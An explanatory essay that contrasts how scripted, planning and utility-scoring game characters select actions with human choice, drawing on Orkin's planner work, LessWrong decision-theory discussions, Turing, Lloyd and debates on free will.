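# Scripted game characters and human choice: how a program's action selection differs from a person's

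## A game guard, a human player and the question between them

Action selection is how a system determines what to do next. Researchers use the term for robots, animals and people, and for acts ranging from twitching a muscle to starting a war. It also applies to video game characters. A non-player character, or NPC, is controlled by the program rather than by a human player. The name comes from tabletop role-playing games, where a referee spoke and acted for every innkeeper and monster the players met. In video games the program does this, usually by running a script that a developer wrote. For example, a shopkeeper greets anyone who walks in, and a guard attacks anyone who comes too close.

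People seem to choose their actions differently, by wanting something and working out how to get it. The contrast is familiar enough that since about 2018 people online have used "NPC" as an insult for someone who supposedly cannot form his own opinions. It is less clear whether the difference is one of kind, because some game characters run on programs that search for a way to reach a goal, and people do a great deal out of habit. Companies now also sell "agents" built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text), and nobody scripts those line by line.

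### Three pursuers at a door

Someone runs into an office, slams the door and leans against it as a pursuer comes down the corridor. The pursuer could also go around the outside of the building to the office window. *Three States and a Plan*, by the game programmer Jeff Orkin (2006), describes a version of this scene in the shooter *F.E.A.R.*, where a soldier that plans its actions tries the door, kicks it and then dives through the window.

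Suppose the pursuer is a guard that runs on a script, a set of responses that an author wrote in advance, one for each situation he foresaw. For a closed door, he wrote "push the door", so the program plays the pushing animation whenever it detects a closed door. If the person inside holds the door shut, the program repeats the animation until the person lets go or the game ends. Scripts can be more sophisticated. *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003) describes a spy game, *No One Lives Forever 2*, whose characters ran through hard-coded sequences with conditional branches. But the characters could follow only the branches that the developers had written in advance.

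The script can be replaced with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. Here the goal is for the guard to reach the person in the office. The developer supplies a stock of actions and specifies what must be true before each one can run and what it changes, but writes no instruction for what to do when someone leans on a door. Orkin likened the search to the way a game finds a route across a map, except that each step is an action. The first search returns the obvious plan, which is to go to the door, open it and go in. When the door does not open, the program records that the door is impassable and searches again. Plans that use the door are no longer valid, so the new plan takes the guard round the building and through the window.

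The last pursuer is a human player, who steers a character down the same corridor. She tries the door, tries it harder, then remembers a window she passed and runs to it. To someone inside the office, her character looks much like the planning guard.

### Policy, goal and world model

A policy is the complete mapping from what a system has observed to what it does. All three pursuers have one. The scripted guard's policy is written in the code almost as a list. The planning guard's program computes each response when the situation comes up, but a tester could list its policy too by running the program in every situation the game allows. A system can therefore have a policy whether or not it searches, compares or predicts.

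Programmers use the word "goal" loosely. In the strict sense, a goal is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about, so its actions change when the means to that outcome change. The planning guard has a goal in this sense. The scripted guard has none, although its author surely had one when he wrote the line about pushing. Labeling a routine a "goal" in the code does not make it one in the strict sense. As Orkin reported, a character in *No One Lives Forever 2* typically had about 25 routines that the developers called goals, such as "Patrol" and "Chase", with one in control at any moment. The program kept recalculating which was most relevant, so the characters did respond to events, but once a routine took control, its steps ran as written. By the strict definition, this is selection among scripts, which is more than following a single script but less than what the planner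 does.

A world model is an internal representation from which a system can predict the results of actions it has not taken. The planning guard has a small one, made up of stored facts about the present and the recorded effects of each action. While the guard is still in the corridor, the program can use it to work out what would be true after the guard climbed through the window. Orkin's *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* lists the seventeen symbols one game's planner used to describe the state of the world, including whether the weapon is loaded and whether the target is dead. (Other parts of the program kept track of blocked doors.) The human player also makes predictions. She expects the window to open onto the office, although she has never seen the room from that side, and she expects things for which the planner has no symbol, such as that the noise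 of the glass will startle the person inside.

### Four questions in place of one

"Is the program different from the person?" runs together at least four questions, and they call for different evidence.

Some people would decide whether a system is an agent entirely by how it gets from observation to action. A reader replying to Anna Salamon's post *Decision theory*, on the web forum LessWrong, defined an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs and returns the one that best satisfies its preferences. The reader argued that nobody can therefore classify a system as an agent without looking at its internal dynamics. A planet is not an agent under this definition, because it does no computation that anyone could interpret as weighing alternatives. The scripted guard does compute, but it has only one response at the door and no alternatives to compare it with.

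An observer can learn something about a system without opening it up by watching what it does when the situation changes. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly to a magnet, but if someone lays a card over its poles, they press against the card forever. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way to her. The filings' path is constant, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accidents, but with the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He took the pursuit of ends by a choice of means to be the mark of mind, and he thought that we all use this test to tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one. At the door, the scripted guard behaves like the filings, while the planning guard, a kind of machine James did not have to consider,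 behaves like Romeo.

A developer gave the planning guard its goal. Orkin noted that if a designer puts a character in a level without giving it any goals, it does nothing, even when the player is in view. The game's designers also proposed the human player's goal of catching the fugitive, but she adopted it by playing on. She can drop it to go and make dinner when she is hungry, though she did not choose to be hungry.

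Does the system understand its actions, and does it answer for them? Understanding would mean knowing what doors and pursuits are, beyond storing the fact that a particular door is impassable. Answering for an act means giving reasons for it and taking the blame. Other players can demand an explanation from a player who torments a beginner, but they complain to the studio when a guard walks through a wall.

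Small changes to the scene can separate these answers, although in the plain version the scripted guard seems to rank lowest on every count and the person highest. Suppose a developer notices the trick with the door and adds a line to the scripted guard's program: if the door stays shut after two pushes, go round to the window. The guard now gets into the office, and nobody who watches this one chase can tell it from the planning guard. Orkin acknowledged that older techniques could have produced any one of his own soldiers' behaviours, but wrote that the combination of them all had become unmanageable. Conversely, if a developer leaves climbing out of the planning guard's available actions, its search finds no plan and it gets no further than the original scripted guard, although the two programs still choose their actions in quite different ways.

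The player may resemble the scripted guard when she acts out of habit. On her fiftieth run through the level, she turns towards the window without thinking. James observed that habit can make actions automatic that once needed conscious intelligence, such as walking, buttoning, playing the piano and saying one's prayers. He called such acts "machine-like yet purposive". But the player can still explain afterwards why she went to the window, and other players can still blame her for it.

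A flexible response does not obviously involve understanding either. James also described a standard experiment of his day on a headless frog. When an experimenter puts acid on its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot, and if he amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery could not switch legs in this way, so the movement must have a purpose. James presented their reasoning without judging whether it was adequate. Game players have drawn a similar inference from speech. One wrote on a forum that the soldiers in Orkin's game not only gave each other orders but actually carried them out. Orkin himself called this "smoke and mirrors", since the code first decided what the squad would do and only then added the dialogue. The soldiers did plan their individual movements, so the player was partly right about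 their abilities, but they were not acting on each other's spoken orders.

### What a verdict is for

A verdict can help predict what a system will do in situations that nobody foresaw. With a scripted guard, a tester looks for the line of the script that the new situation will trigger, and if no line fits, he should expect something useless. If the guard pursues a goal, he can instead ask which actions would achieve it. Orkin gave the example of an unarmed character near a mounted laser, in a level where the generator is off. The planner can produce a sequence that starts with turning on the generator, even if no developer ever thought of that combination. Someone who knew only the goal and the available actions could have predicted the detour.

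Redwood Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, describes an AI system's "motivations" as a model of its input and output that helps people predict its decisions, without claiming that the mechanism contains anything like a motivation or a belief. This is in tension with the LessWrong reader's insistence on internal dynamics. Both may be right if they are answering different questions, since people can predict well where the guard will go next without knowing how its program selects the move.

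But it can be too easy to describe behaviour in terms of goals. One proposal counts any behaviour as goal-directed if an observer can model it as maximising expected utility, which is the average payoff of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* rejects this as a way to capture the behaviour that worries its author, and looks instead at how a system generalises to novel circumstances. The scripted guard shows one difficulty with the proposal, because endlessly pushing a door is optimal if pushing it has a high enough payoff. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more thorough doubt. They accept that predicting complex agents depends on attributing goals to them, but after examining attempts to detect goals in behaviour and in a system's internal states, they conclude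 that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, calling a guard goal-directed may still help to predict what it does, but two careful judges might disagree about the same guard without either being mistaken.

The other use is classification. People who buy, supervise or regulate software want to know whether to treat a product as an agent or as automation, and engineers and lawmakers have drawn that line for their own purposes. The distinction affects, for example, how someone reviews a program that pays refunds. If a programmer laid down the program's sequence of checks, the reviewer can go through that sequence. If the program selects its own steps, the reviewer also has to ask which steps it can select and what it will do with a claim unlike any in the tests.

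### The order of work

How much anyone can find out depends on access. A developer can open the guard's source code and read it. No such text exists for the player. A language model falls somewhere between them: engineers can inspect every number in it, but training set those numbers and no programmer wrote them as instructions. A method that is to serve for all three has to combine reading with watching and with experiment. It can go in this order:

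1. Settle what "fixed instructions" means, since the scripted guard and the planning guard both run on code that stays the same throughout the game.
2. Read the mechanism by which the system picks its actions, as far as anyone knows it.
3. Watch the behaviour, and note every explanation that fits it.
4. Intervene: hold the door, then bar the window as well, and see what changes.
5. Score the rival explanations by how well each predicts what the system does.
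6. Look inside for signs that the system computes its answers, or merely retrieves them.
7. State the verdict feature by feature, so that "it searches for a route" does not pass for "it understands the chase".

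## Can a program with fixed instructions choose?

People who deny that a game character chooses anything usually say that a program only does what somebody told it to do. Ada Lovelace made this point in the 1840s in her published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. She warned readers against exaggerating its powers and wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it ..."

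A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that the machines she knew gave her no reason to believe that a machine could think for itself, but he did not accept that this settled what machines can do. One version of her objection holds that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, mostly because he had predicted their behavior hastily and got it wrong. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. The deeper mistake, he thought, was to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences, because working them out then seems to have no merit.

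The planning guard's developer is in this position: he typed in every action himself, and the route through the window may still surprise him.

### Fixed instructions and fixed responses

An adding program runs the same instructions every time, but nobody wrote down that 48,213 plus 9,977 makes 58,190. The programmer wrote instructions for adding, and the program computes the sum when someone asks for it. The scripted guard's instruction, "push the door", is also its response. The planning guard's developer wrote the search procedure and the list of actions but not the dive through the window, which the program computes from these and the state of the door.

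Learning separates them further. Turing proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. In a simple version, a punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it did shortly before, and a reward makes it more likely to. That rule never changes, but the machine's response to the same order may change as it learns. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, though he said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

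Someone who sides with Lovelace can fall back on the weaker claim that a program's complete state and inputs allow only one output. This is true of the planning guard, which will dive through the same window again if a tester restores the level exactly, including any random numbers the game draws. But this claim is about determinism, the idea that the past fully settles what happens next. It doesn't depend on following a script, and it may also be true of the player.

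### Determinism in programs and brains

Turing thought that people who contrast themselves with machines often confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a body, such as Turing's example that a man will squeak if you pinch him. Nobody has a rule of conduct for every situation. A driver may have none for a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together, but laws of behaviour may still govern what the driver's body does next. People can find such laws only by observation, and no amount of observation would justify concluding that there are none.

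Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage. When someone entered a sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from these outputs what it would return for a number nobody had tried. The program followed a short, exact law, but an outside observer had little hope of discovering it.

If the brain follows physical law, the player at the door is in the same position as the planning guard, except that nobody can read her program. Physics may leave some room for chance, because quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of many events. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, recounts how the physicists Arthur Eddington and Arthur Compton tried to find freedom in this chance. Compton imagined an amplifier that would enlarge tiny quantum fluctuations until they could affect the brain.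 The philosopher Karl Popper objected that a free decision is not a random one. A person who tosses a coin because she cannot make up her mind has not made the decision herself. An engineer could also wire a quantum source of random numbers into a game, and few people would think this made the scripted guard any freer.

Incompatibilists, who hold that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world, can accept everything said so far about brains and programs and still conclude that neither chooses. Suppose the state of the world before the player was born, together with the laws of nature, settles that she will run to the window. She had no control over either, so it is hard to see how running to the window is up to her. Her weighing of the options does not help, because that too was settled before she was born.

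Other incompatibilists, called libertarians in this debate, think that people sometimes act freely and that determinism must therefore be false. Robert Kane's version, the most widely discussed, focuses on moments of inner conflict, such as when someone is torn between doing what is right and doing what is good for herself. He argues that her effort to choose one way is undetermined, and that the outcome is hers because the effort is hers. This answers Popper better than a coin toss would, since the chance enters through the person's own effort. If Kane is right, some human decisions differ in kind from anything the planning guard does. But his account leaves the physical mechanism vague, and no experiment has shown that brains contain such a mechanism.

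Compatibilists hold that people can choose freely even if determinism is true, and Lloyd says a solid plurality of philosophers hold this view. They need to explain what choosing is without requiring an escape from physical law. That explanation could then apply to a program too.

### Listing the options and taking the best

Anna Salamon offered one candidate on LessWrong, which she called the could/would/should algorithm. It works in three steps:

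1. The system has a list of alternatives, a₁ to aₙ, which it labels as actions it "could" take.
2. For each alternative aᵢ it computes a number U(aᵢ), the payoff it expects it "would" get by taking that action.
3. It searches these numbers for the highest and carries out the action that goes with it, which is the one it "should" take.

At the office, such a program might assign a payoff of 1 to pushing the door again, 8 to going round by the window and 0 to standing still, then send the guard to the window. The definition does not require the numbers to be any good, so a developer could make them up. Salamon recognized this and presented the algorithm as a puzzle in four pieces.

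These algorithms are common. People roughly fit the description, as do some animals and many chess and scheduling programs, which suggests that the structure is useful for something. But rivers, thermostats and evolution change the world without it.

A could/would/should algorithm is a deterministic physical system. It goes through one sequence of movements, some of which we call "examining alternatives" and others "taking an action". Its usefulness therefore can't be explained the way many people picture it, with careful thought picking the best of several options that are really open. Salamon asked why such a system should do better than a deterministic system built in some other way.

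The estimates people use when considering a chess move must have some property that makes them worth computing, since arbitrary labels would not help anyone. Nobody had said exactly what that property was or how to build a program whose estimates had it.

Finally, the estimates seem to be about impossible worlds. If the guard is certain to take the window, then an estimate of what would happen if it pushed the door is about something that cannot happen. A program that reasoned carelessly about this might conclude that if it pushed the door, the laws of physics would have broken.

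Salamon partly explained why it is useful for a program to choose its actions as it runs. A designer with unlimited time could work out the best response to every situation in advance and write them all into the program. A designer with limited time does better to let the program wait until a situation arises and work out a response then. A chess program, for example, can use all its computation on the position that results from its opponent's move.

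Wei Dai, the LessWrong reader whose definition of an agent appeared earlier, defines the term more loosely than Salamon does. For him, an agent has to evaluate several outputs, but only what he calls a "consequentialist" agent has to predict what they would lead to. A program that ranked its possible replies by politeness would therefore be an agent.

Gary Drescher had made a similar distinction in his book *Good and Real* (2006). A situation-action machine stores rules that pair situations with actions. A choice machine works out what would follow from different actions and selects one based on those results. Drescher argued that a choice machine really chooses, even if the whole universe is deterministic. The scripted guard is a situation-action machine, and the planning guard is a simple choice machine.

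### The pebble that picks its best option

Silas Barta, another participant in the discussion, objected that anything fits Salamon's description. A planet "should" move as it does under gravity, and it "could" go elsewhere if the bodies around it had other masses. He made the same point with a pebble. An observer who knew the laws of physics could compute what the pebble would do in any circumstances. If the observer then assigned a payoff of zero to everything except what the pebble actually does, the pebble would count as always taking its best option.

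Vladimir Nesov, who had a related worry, wrote that an agent is just one kind of jumble of wires and that a table could list everything it does. He distrusted any theory that finds preferences in people but cannot find them in a tree or a rock, however ridiculous those preferences might be. Wei Dai replied that a brain is clearly running a computation that evaluates options, and that a tree is not. Nesov did not really dispute this, but said he knew of no way to make the judgement precise. Someone who has just died can affect the world no more than a tree can, so the difference must lie in internal structure. A theory that draws a line there needs a better justification for where the line falls than resemblance to human beings.

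One reply was that a system counts as a could/would/should algorithm if and only if someone could, in principle, physically extract the options it considered and the value it gave to each. Nobody has the technology to do this with a human brain, so we may not always know whether a system qualifies, but the distinction does not depend on our knowing. Wei Dai took a similar view of the dead man, whose algorithm someone could in theory still retrieve until his brain decayed.

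Barta doubted that this would exclude the pebble, since the laws of physics operate in every part of it. But the observer lists the pebble's options and assigns the zeros himself, and he can do so only after working out what the pebble will do. With the planning guard, a tester can find the stored actions in memory, change what the program has recorded about the window, and watch the guard take another route. Barta had used similar reasoning to deny that a rock is a computer. He argued that to read a desired calculation into a rock's random jostling, the interpreter has to keep lengthening his interpretation until it contains the whole calculation and the rock contributes nothing.

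Nesov argued instead that saying the planet wants to minimise its action, a quantity from mechanics, is as arbitrary as saying it wants to be a whale. Physicists can describe the planet's path as the one that minimises this quantity, which makes it sound like a preference. But they can describe the same path with many other quantities, and nothing marks out one of them as what the planet wants.

Barta also objected that people rarely deliberate in this way. He argued that they often react too quickly for the brain to have formed and compared several responses, and that even when they believe they are weighing options, they often follow a gut feeling and bend the reasons to fit. Experiments could show how often this happens. If he is right, fewer human actions are choices in Salamon's sense than people suppose, but the rest would still be choices by that definition.

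### A program that reasons about its own output

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Vladimir Slepnev, 2010) addresses the remaining puzzle, about impossible worlds, with two short programs. agent() returns a number that stands for an action, and world() runs agent() and returns a payoff. Both are deterministic, and agent() has access to the source code of both, so it has complete information. The task is to write an agent() that makes world() return the highest possible payoff, without knowing beforehand which world() it will face.

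Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player may take a closed box alone or together with another box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. In Slepnev's version, action 1 means taking the closed box and action 2 means taking both. The program world() runs agent() once to determine what the closed box contains and once to determine which boxes the player takes.

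The program agent() searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U". If agent() returns 2, world() leaves the closed box empty, adds the $1,000 and returns 1,000. If agent() returns 1, world() fills the closed box, adds nothing and returns 1,000,000. The program can prove both implications from the code of world(), without examining how it reaches its own decision. When the search ends, it picks the proved statement with the largest payoff and returns the action in it, which here is 1.

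So the program never returns 2, and "agent() = 2" is false. In ordinary logic, an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. Therefore "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" is true, but so is "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5,000,000". If agent() had found a proof of the second implication, it would have taken both boxes and received only $1,000.

Slepnev's explanation of why this does not happen is odd, and he advised people to read it more than once. Suppose the program could prove two different payoffs for action 2. Together, the proofs would show that taking action 2 leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including a payoff above a million, so the program would return 2. But then the premise of the proofs, that the program returns 2, would be true, so the contradiction would be real and the arithmetic behind the proofs would be inconsistent.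 As long as arithmetic is consistent and the search is long enough, each action has a single provable payoff. The program can compare actions it will never take, and it cannot prove during the search that they are impossible.

This safety depends on the program being unable to prove too early what it will do. If it could prove that it would not return 1, it could prove any payoff for action 1. Such a proof is called spurious because it rests only on the fact that the action will not happen. A spurious proof can make its own conclusion true. Suppose the search shows that action 1 implies a payoff of 5 and action 2 implies 1,000. The program then returns 2, so the statement about action 1 is true because its premise is false. This does not show that the payoff would have been only 5 if the program had taken action 1.

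The commenter who raised this case doubted that it would mislead Slepnev's original program, but constructed a variant that does go wrong. In the variant, agent() uses probabilities instead of requiring proofs. Action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A faulty estimator assigns 99% probability to each of two statements, "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The program therefore takes action 2 and receives 5. Because it never takes action 1, both statements turn out to be true. In March 2012 another post on the forum gave an example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs for agents of this family.

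One defence is to ensure that the program cannot rule out any of its actions in advance. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) developed Slepnev's idea, and in the discussion below it Nesov described a "chicken" rule, under which the program immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. This would make the proof false, so a consistent system can contain no such proof. Even without the rule, it would be very hard for the program to prove what it was going to do, because it would have to show that no proof of a higher payoff was still to come. That would require assuming that its own reasoning is consistent, which systems of this kind cannot prove.

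Nesov also asked how a program can control the output of world() when the code has already determined it. He answered that the program usually cannot infer that output, but it can settle the truth of statements about its own decision by acting. By returning 1, it makes "agent() = 1" true, so world() outputs the million. The code determined this output all along, partly through the program's own search.

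A simpler method would be to replace agent() in the code of world() with each possible number, run the result and choose the number with the best outcome. That works for Slepnev's version. Nesov gave another version in which the predictor runs a separate program, agent2(), which always returns the same answer as agent() but has quite different code. If agent() varies only its own action and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always looks better by $1,000. If it can prove that the two programs agree, it can infer that its decision also determines the prediction.

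Slepnev conceded that the method is completely impractical. The program needs the full code of its world and unlimited computing time, and its reasoning covers only its own possible actions. He wrote that it would "fail miserably" if it reasoned about another agent's possible actions in the same way. A human player doesn't have her world's code and judges what would happen at the door from her experience of doors. Still, the example counters the common argument that a deterministic system with complete knowledge could have no use for the idea of what it could do instead.

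### Waiting for one's own decision

Slepnev's program has to run its search before it can predict what it will do. Lloyd argued that the same is true of deciders in general, including people, and that this is why they feel free.

Lloyd began with the halting problem, Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish. If a decision is a computation, no general method can determine whether someone will reach a decision, let alone which one. But real deciders have limited time. A dog that has not decided to flee by a certain moment will have to fight. Lloyd therefore proved a second result, in which each decider must answer yes or no within a time limit, and failing to answer counts as no.

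A table could have a numbered row for each decider and a numbered column for each problem, with each entry showing the answer that decider gives within the limit. If a general method could compute any entry as quickly as the decider itself, someone could build a contrary decider that, given problem number k, uses the method to find decider k's answer and gives the opposite. The contrary decider would have its own row, say number 12. On problem 12 it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts. The same reasoning applies when a decider tries to predict itself, and Lloyd concluded that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself."

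The theorem concerns methods that work for every decider and every problem, so many particular decisions are still easy to predict. Lloyd used himself as an example. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

From these results Lloyd built a test that a decider gives to itself. It has four questions: whether the decider makes decisions, whether it does so by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate, whether it can model its own behaviour and that of others at least in part, and whether it can predict its own decisions beforehand. A decider that answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and cannot model anything. A phone's operating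 system does much better, since it has to allocate memory and processing time to itself as well as to the apps. Lloyd did not claim that the operating system is conscious. Whether such a program could understand anything is a separate question, and the philosopher John Searle denied that it could.

The test is no use for judging a game character from outside, because a developer could script the four answers. Lloyd accepted that a simple automaton could cheat in this way. Unpredictability is also a poor sign of choosing. Turing's number program at Manchester was very unpredictable, but he did not suggest that it compared alternatives. Lloyd's wife could predict what he would order at the restaurant, even though he was comparing dishes. Lloyd's argument is better as an explanation of why a choice feels open to the person making it.

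### Deliberation needs copies

A physics paper distinguishes more sharply between a fixed response and a comparison of options. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) asked whether an agent could exist in a purely quantum system, without the interactions that give everyday objects their definite states. They required an agent to build a world model, use it to evaluate the consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

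In an everyday example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Rain is 80% likely. Exercise is worth 5 to her and getting wet costs her 10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 if it stays dry. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. To compare the options, she has to simulate the morning on two copies of the same mental model, once with herself walking and once with herself on the bus.

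Ordinary computers copy data easily, but a theorem of quantum mechanics shows that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, so given the superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the machine must produce α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩. Two true copies of the superposition would also contain the terms |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩. The two results agree only if α or β is zero, so the machine fails to copy any other superposition. Approximate copying is possible, but the quality falls as the number of copies grows.

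Adlam and colleagues then supposed that the environment supplied as many perfect copies as the agent wanted. The agent could try each action on a separate copy, but it still could not reliably carry out the best one, because no linear process can compare the results and apply only the best action for every possible state. In one example, the agent had to bring a system into the state |0⟩ and could either leave it alone or flip it. If left alone, the system would have passed a test for that state with probability 0.75. When a quantum circuit tried both options and acted on the outcome, the probability fell to about 0.625.

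The result applies only to purely quantum systems. Brains and computers both have parts with stable, copyable states, and a brain could use quantum effects somewhere and still deliberate with those parts. The argument doesn't settle whether determinism is true, although it does mean that libertarians such as Kane need to explain where chance enters deliberation. It also depends on accepting the three conditions, which rule out thermostats from the start. A system that applies one fixed operation to every input needs no copies, so a purely quantum machine could follow the scripted guard's rule exactly, but it could not reliably compare the door with the window.

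## How game characters pick their actions

Anyone with a game's source code can find out whether its characters compare options, such as a door and a window, before acting. Whenever a character needs something to do, the program runs a routine that looks at certain alternatives and uses a rule to choose one. How much of this the author fixes in advance, and how much the program works out during play, differs between four common designs: the finite-state machine, the behaviour tree, utility scoring and the planner.

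### Finite-state machines

A finite-state machine is a program that is always in one of a few listed states and moves between them by listed rules. A simple guard could have three states, called patrol, chase and attack, and four rules:

| Current state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | The guard sees the player | Chase |
| Chase | The player is within two metres | Attack |
| Chase | The guard has not seen the player for ten seconds | Patrol |
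| Attack | The player is more than two metres away | Chase |

The author set the states, the conditions and what each condition leads to in advance, so during play the program only checks which conditions are true. A tester with this table can predict the guard's mistakes as well as its successes. For example, if the player steps behind a pillar one metre away, the guard will keep swinging at the pillar, because the only rule that ends an attack depends on distance.

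Chasing is a partial exception. The player could be anywhere in the level, so the author cannot write down the route in advance. Games usually compute it with A* (pronounced "A star"), a search method that finds the shortest path through a network of points. Orkin expected game developers to name A* and finite-state machines as the two most common techniques in their field. A guard controlled by the table above may therefore search for a way round a stack of crates, but its program doesn't compare chasing with other actions.

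A designer can draw a diagram of such states in a few minutes, but Isla (2005), in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, pointed out that the diagram doesn't show when to follow each arrow. The arrows also multiply. In *No One Lives Forever 2*, each routine, which the developers called a goal, contained its own state machine. The game's unfit policemen stopped every few seconds to catch their breath, so the chase machine needed a branch that no other character used. Late in development, the team wanted characters to turn on the light when they entered a dark room, and a programmer had to revisit every machine.

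These machines did not share information either. Only the desk-work machine recorded that a character was sitting, so it had to make him stand up before another machine could take over. Orkin recalled that when a player shot a man at his desk, the man finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and then fell to the floor.

### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree arranges a character's possible behaviours as branches in order of priority. The program works through them from the root at short, regular intervals, starting each pass with a signal called a tick. The branches end in actions and conditions, which return success or failure, and an action can also return that it is still running. The nodes above them determine what runs next. A sequence node succeeds only if all its children do, while a selector, or fallback node, tries its children in order until one succeeds. *Flexible Behavior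 Trees* (2022) gives the example of a hungry character whose selector tries an apple if there is no sandwich in the refrigerator.

The guard outside the office could have a selector with four children: attack the player if she is within reach, go in by the door, go in by the window, or patrol. While she holds the door shut, the second child fails, so the program tries the third and the guard sets off for the window. On the next tick, the program starts from the top again and, unless the game has recorded that the door is blocked, sends the guard back to it. Isla called such rapid switching between actions "dithering" and thought it essential to avoid.

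According to *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022), a state machine moves forward from its current state, whereas a behaviour tree has no explicit current state and runs again. This lets the tree react quickly, but the programmer has to store facts such as "the door is blocked" outside it. The choice of design also affects where a reader should look for the logic that picks actions. In robotics, where programmers use both designs, *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) reports that most state-machine systems define their states directly in code, while a popular behaviour-tree library keeps the trees in separate text files.

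The science-fiction shooter *Halo 2* had a tree of about 50 behaviours, and its developers mostly used yes-or-no tests to choose among them. The program goes down a list and runs the first behaviour that can run, and a behaviour higher up can interrupt it on a later tick. The developers could instead have scored each behaviour for relevance and run the one with the highest score. Isla explained that scoring works with two or three behaviours, but that with twenty or more it is almost impossible to adjust the numbers to produce the priorities a designer wants.

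A fixed order causes trouble when priorities depend on the situation. A soldier on the player's side should normally fight rather than climb into a nearby vehicle, but if the player is in the vehicle, he should get in. Isla's team solved this by adding an entry at the top of the list:

1. If the player is in a vehicle, get in.
2. Fight.
3. Get into a vehicle.

The soldier now seems to weigh company against combat, but the program never compares them. A designer did so when writing the list.

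The order of entries also matters when something unexpected happens. If a squad's leader dies, the program adds an entry for fleeing to each follower's tree for a second or two. Higher entries still come first, so a follower who is climbing into the player's vehicle carries on, while one who is fighting may flee. Isla concluded that an entry's place in the tree is as much a part of the decision as the test of whether the entry can run.

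*A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees* (2018) describes such characters as reactive, meaning that designers define them by how they respond to a changing environment, not by a plan that considers contingencies in advance. A large share of modern game characters fit this description. *Flexible Behavior Trees* repeats a claim that behavior trees that respond to events, instead of constantly running from the root, are the industry standard.

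### Utility scoring

Utility scoring replaces the fixed order with numbers that the program computes during play. A well-known example is *The Sims*, a game about running a household. Its simulated people, the Sims, have needs such as hunger, fun and hygiene. *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* (Forbus and Wright, 2001) explains that each object in the house carries numbers, called advertisements, for the needs it can meet. A toilet advertises up to 70 points for the bladder. Feeding the fish in an aquarium advertises between 1 and 11 points of fun, depending on how playful the Sim is. An advertisement can also shrink as the Sim gets farther from the object. When the player has given no orders, the program checks every behaviour the objects offer and selects the one that will make the Sim happiest at that moment.

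A simplified version could multiply the advertised points by the strength of the need and by a factor for distance. In this example, only the 70 and the 11 come from the game:

| Action | Advertised points | Strength of need | Distance factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the toilet | 70 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 28 |
| Eat from the fridge | 50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Feed the fish | 11 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

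The Sim goes to the toilet, although it needs food and fun more. Afterwards, the toilet's score drops to zero and the Sim goes to the fridge. If the player moves the toilet far enough away to lower its distance factor to 0.5, the toilet's score becomes 17.5 and the Sim eats first. The program works out this order from numbers and a formula that the developers had fixed, without a specific rule that eating comes first in that house.

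This is a could/would/should algorithm in Salamon's sense, but for the "would" step the program only reads a number that a developer typed in, without simulating what will happen at the fridge. The developer programs the actual effect separately, so an object could advertise fun and deliver none.

Forbus and Wright demonstrated another weakness with the Joy Booth, an altered shower that raised a Sim's fun, mood and social satisfaction and slightly lowered its hygiene. Sims used it so much that they neglected their friends and lost sleep, and with early versions they kept using it until they collapsed. Each visit scored higher than any other available action at the time, but the score did not include the friendships and sleep the Sim would lose over the following days.

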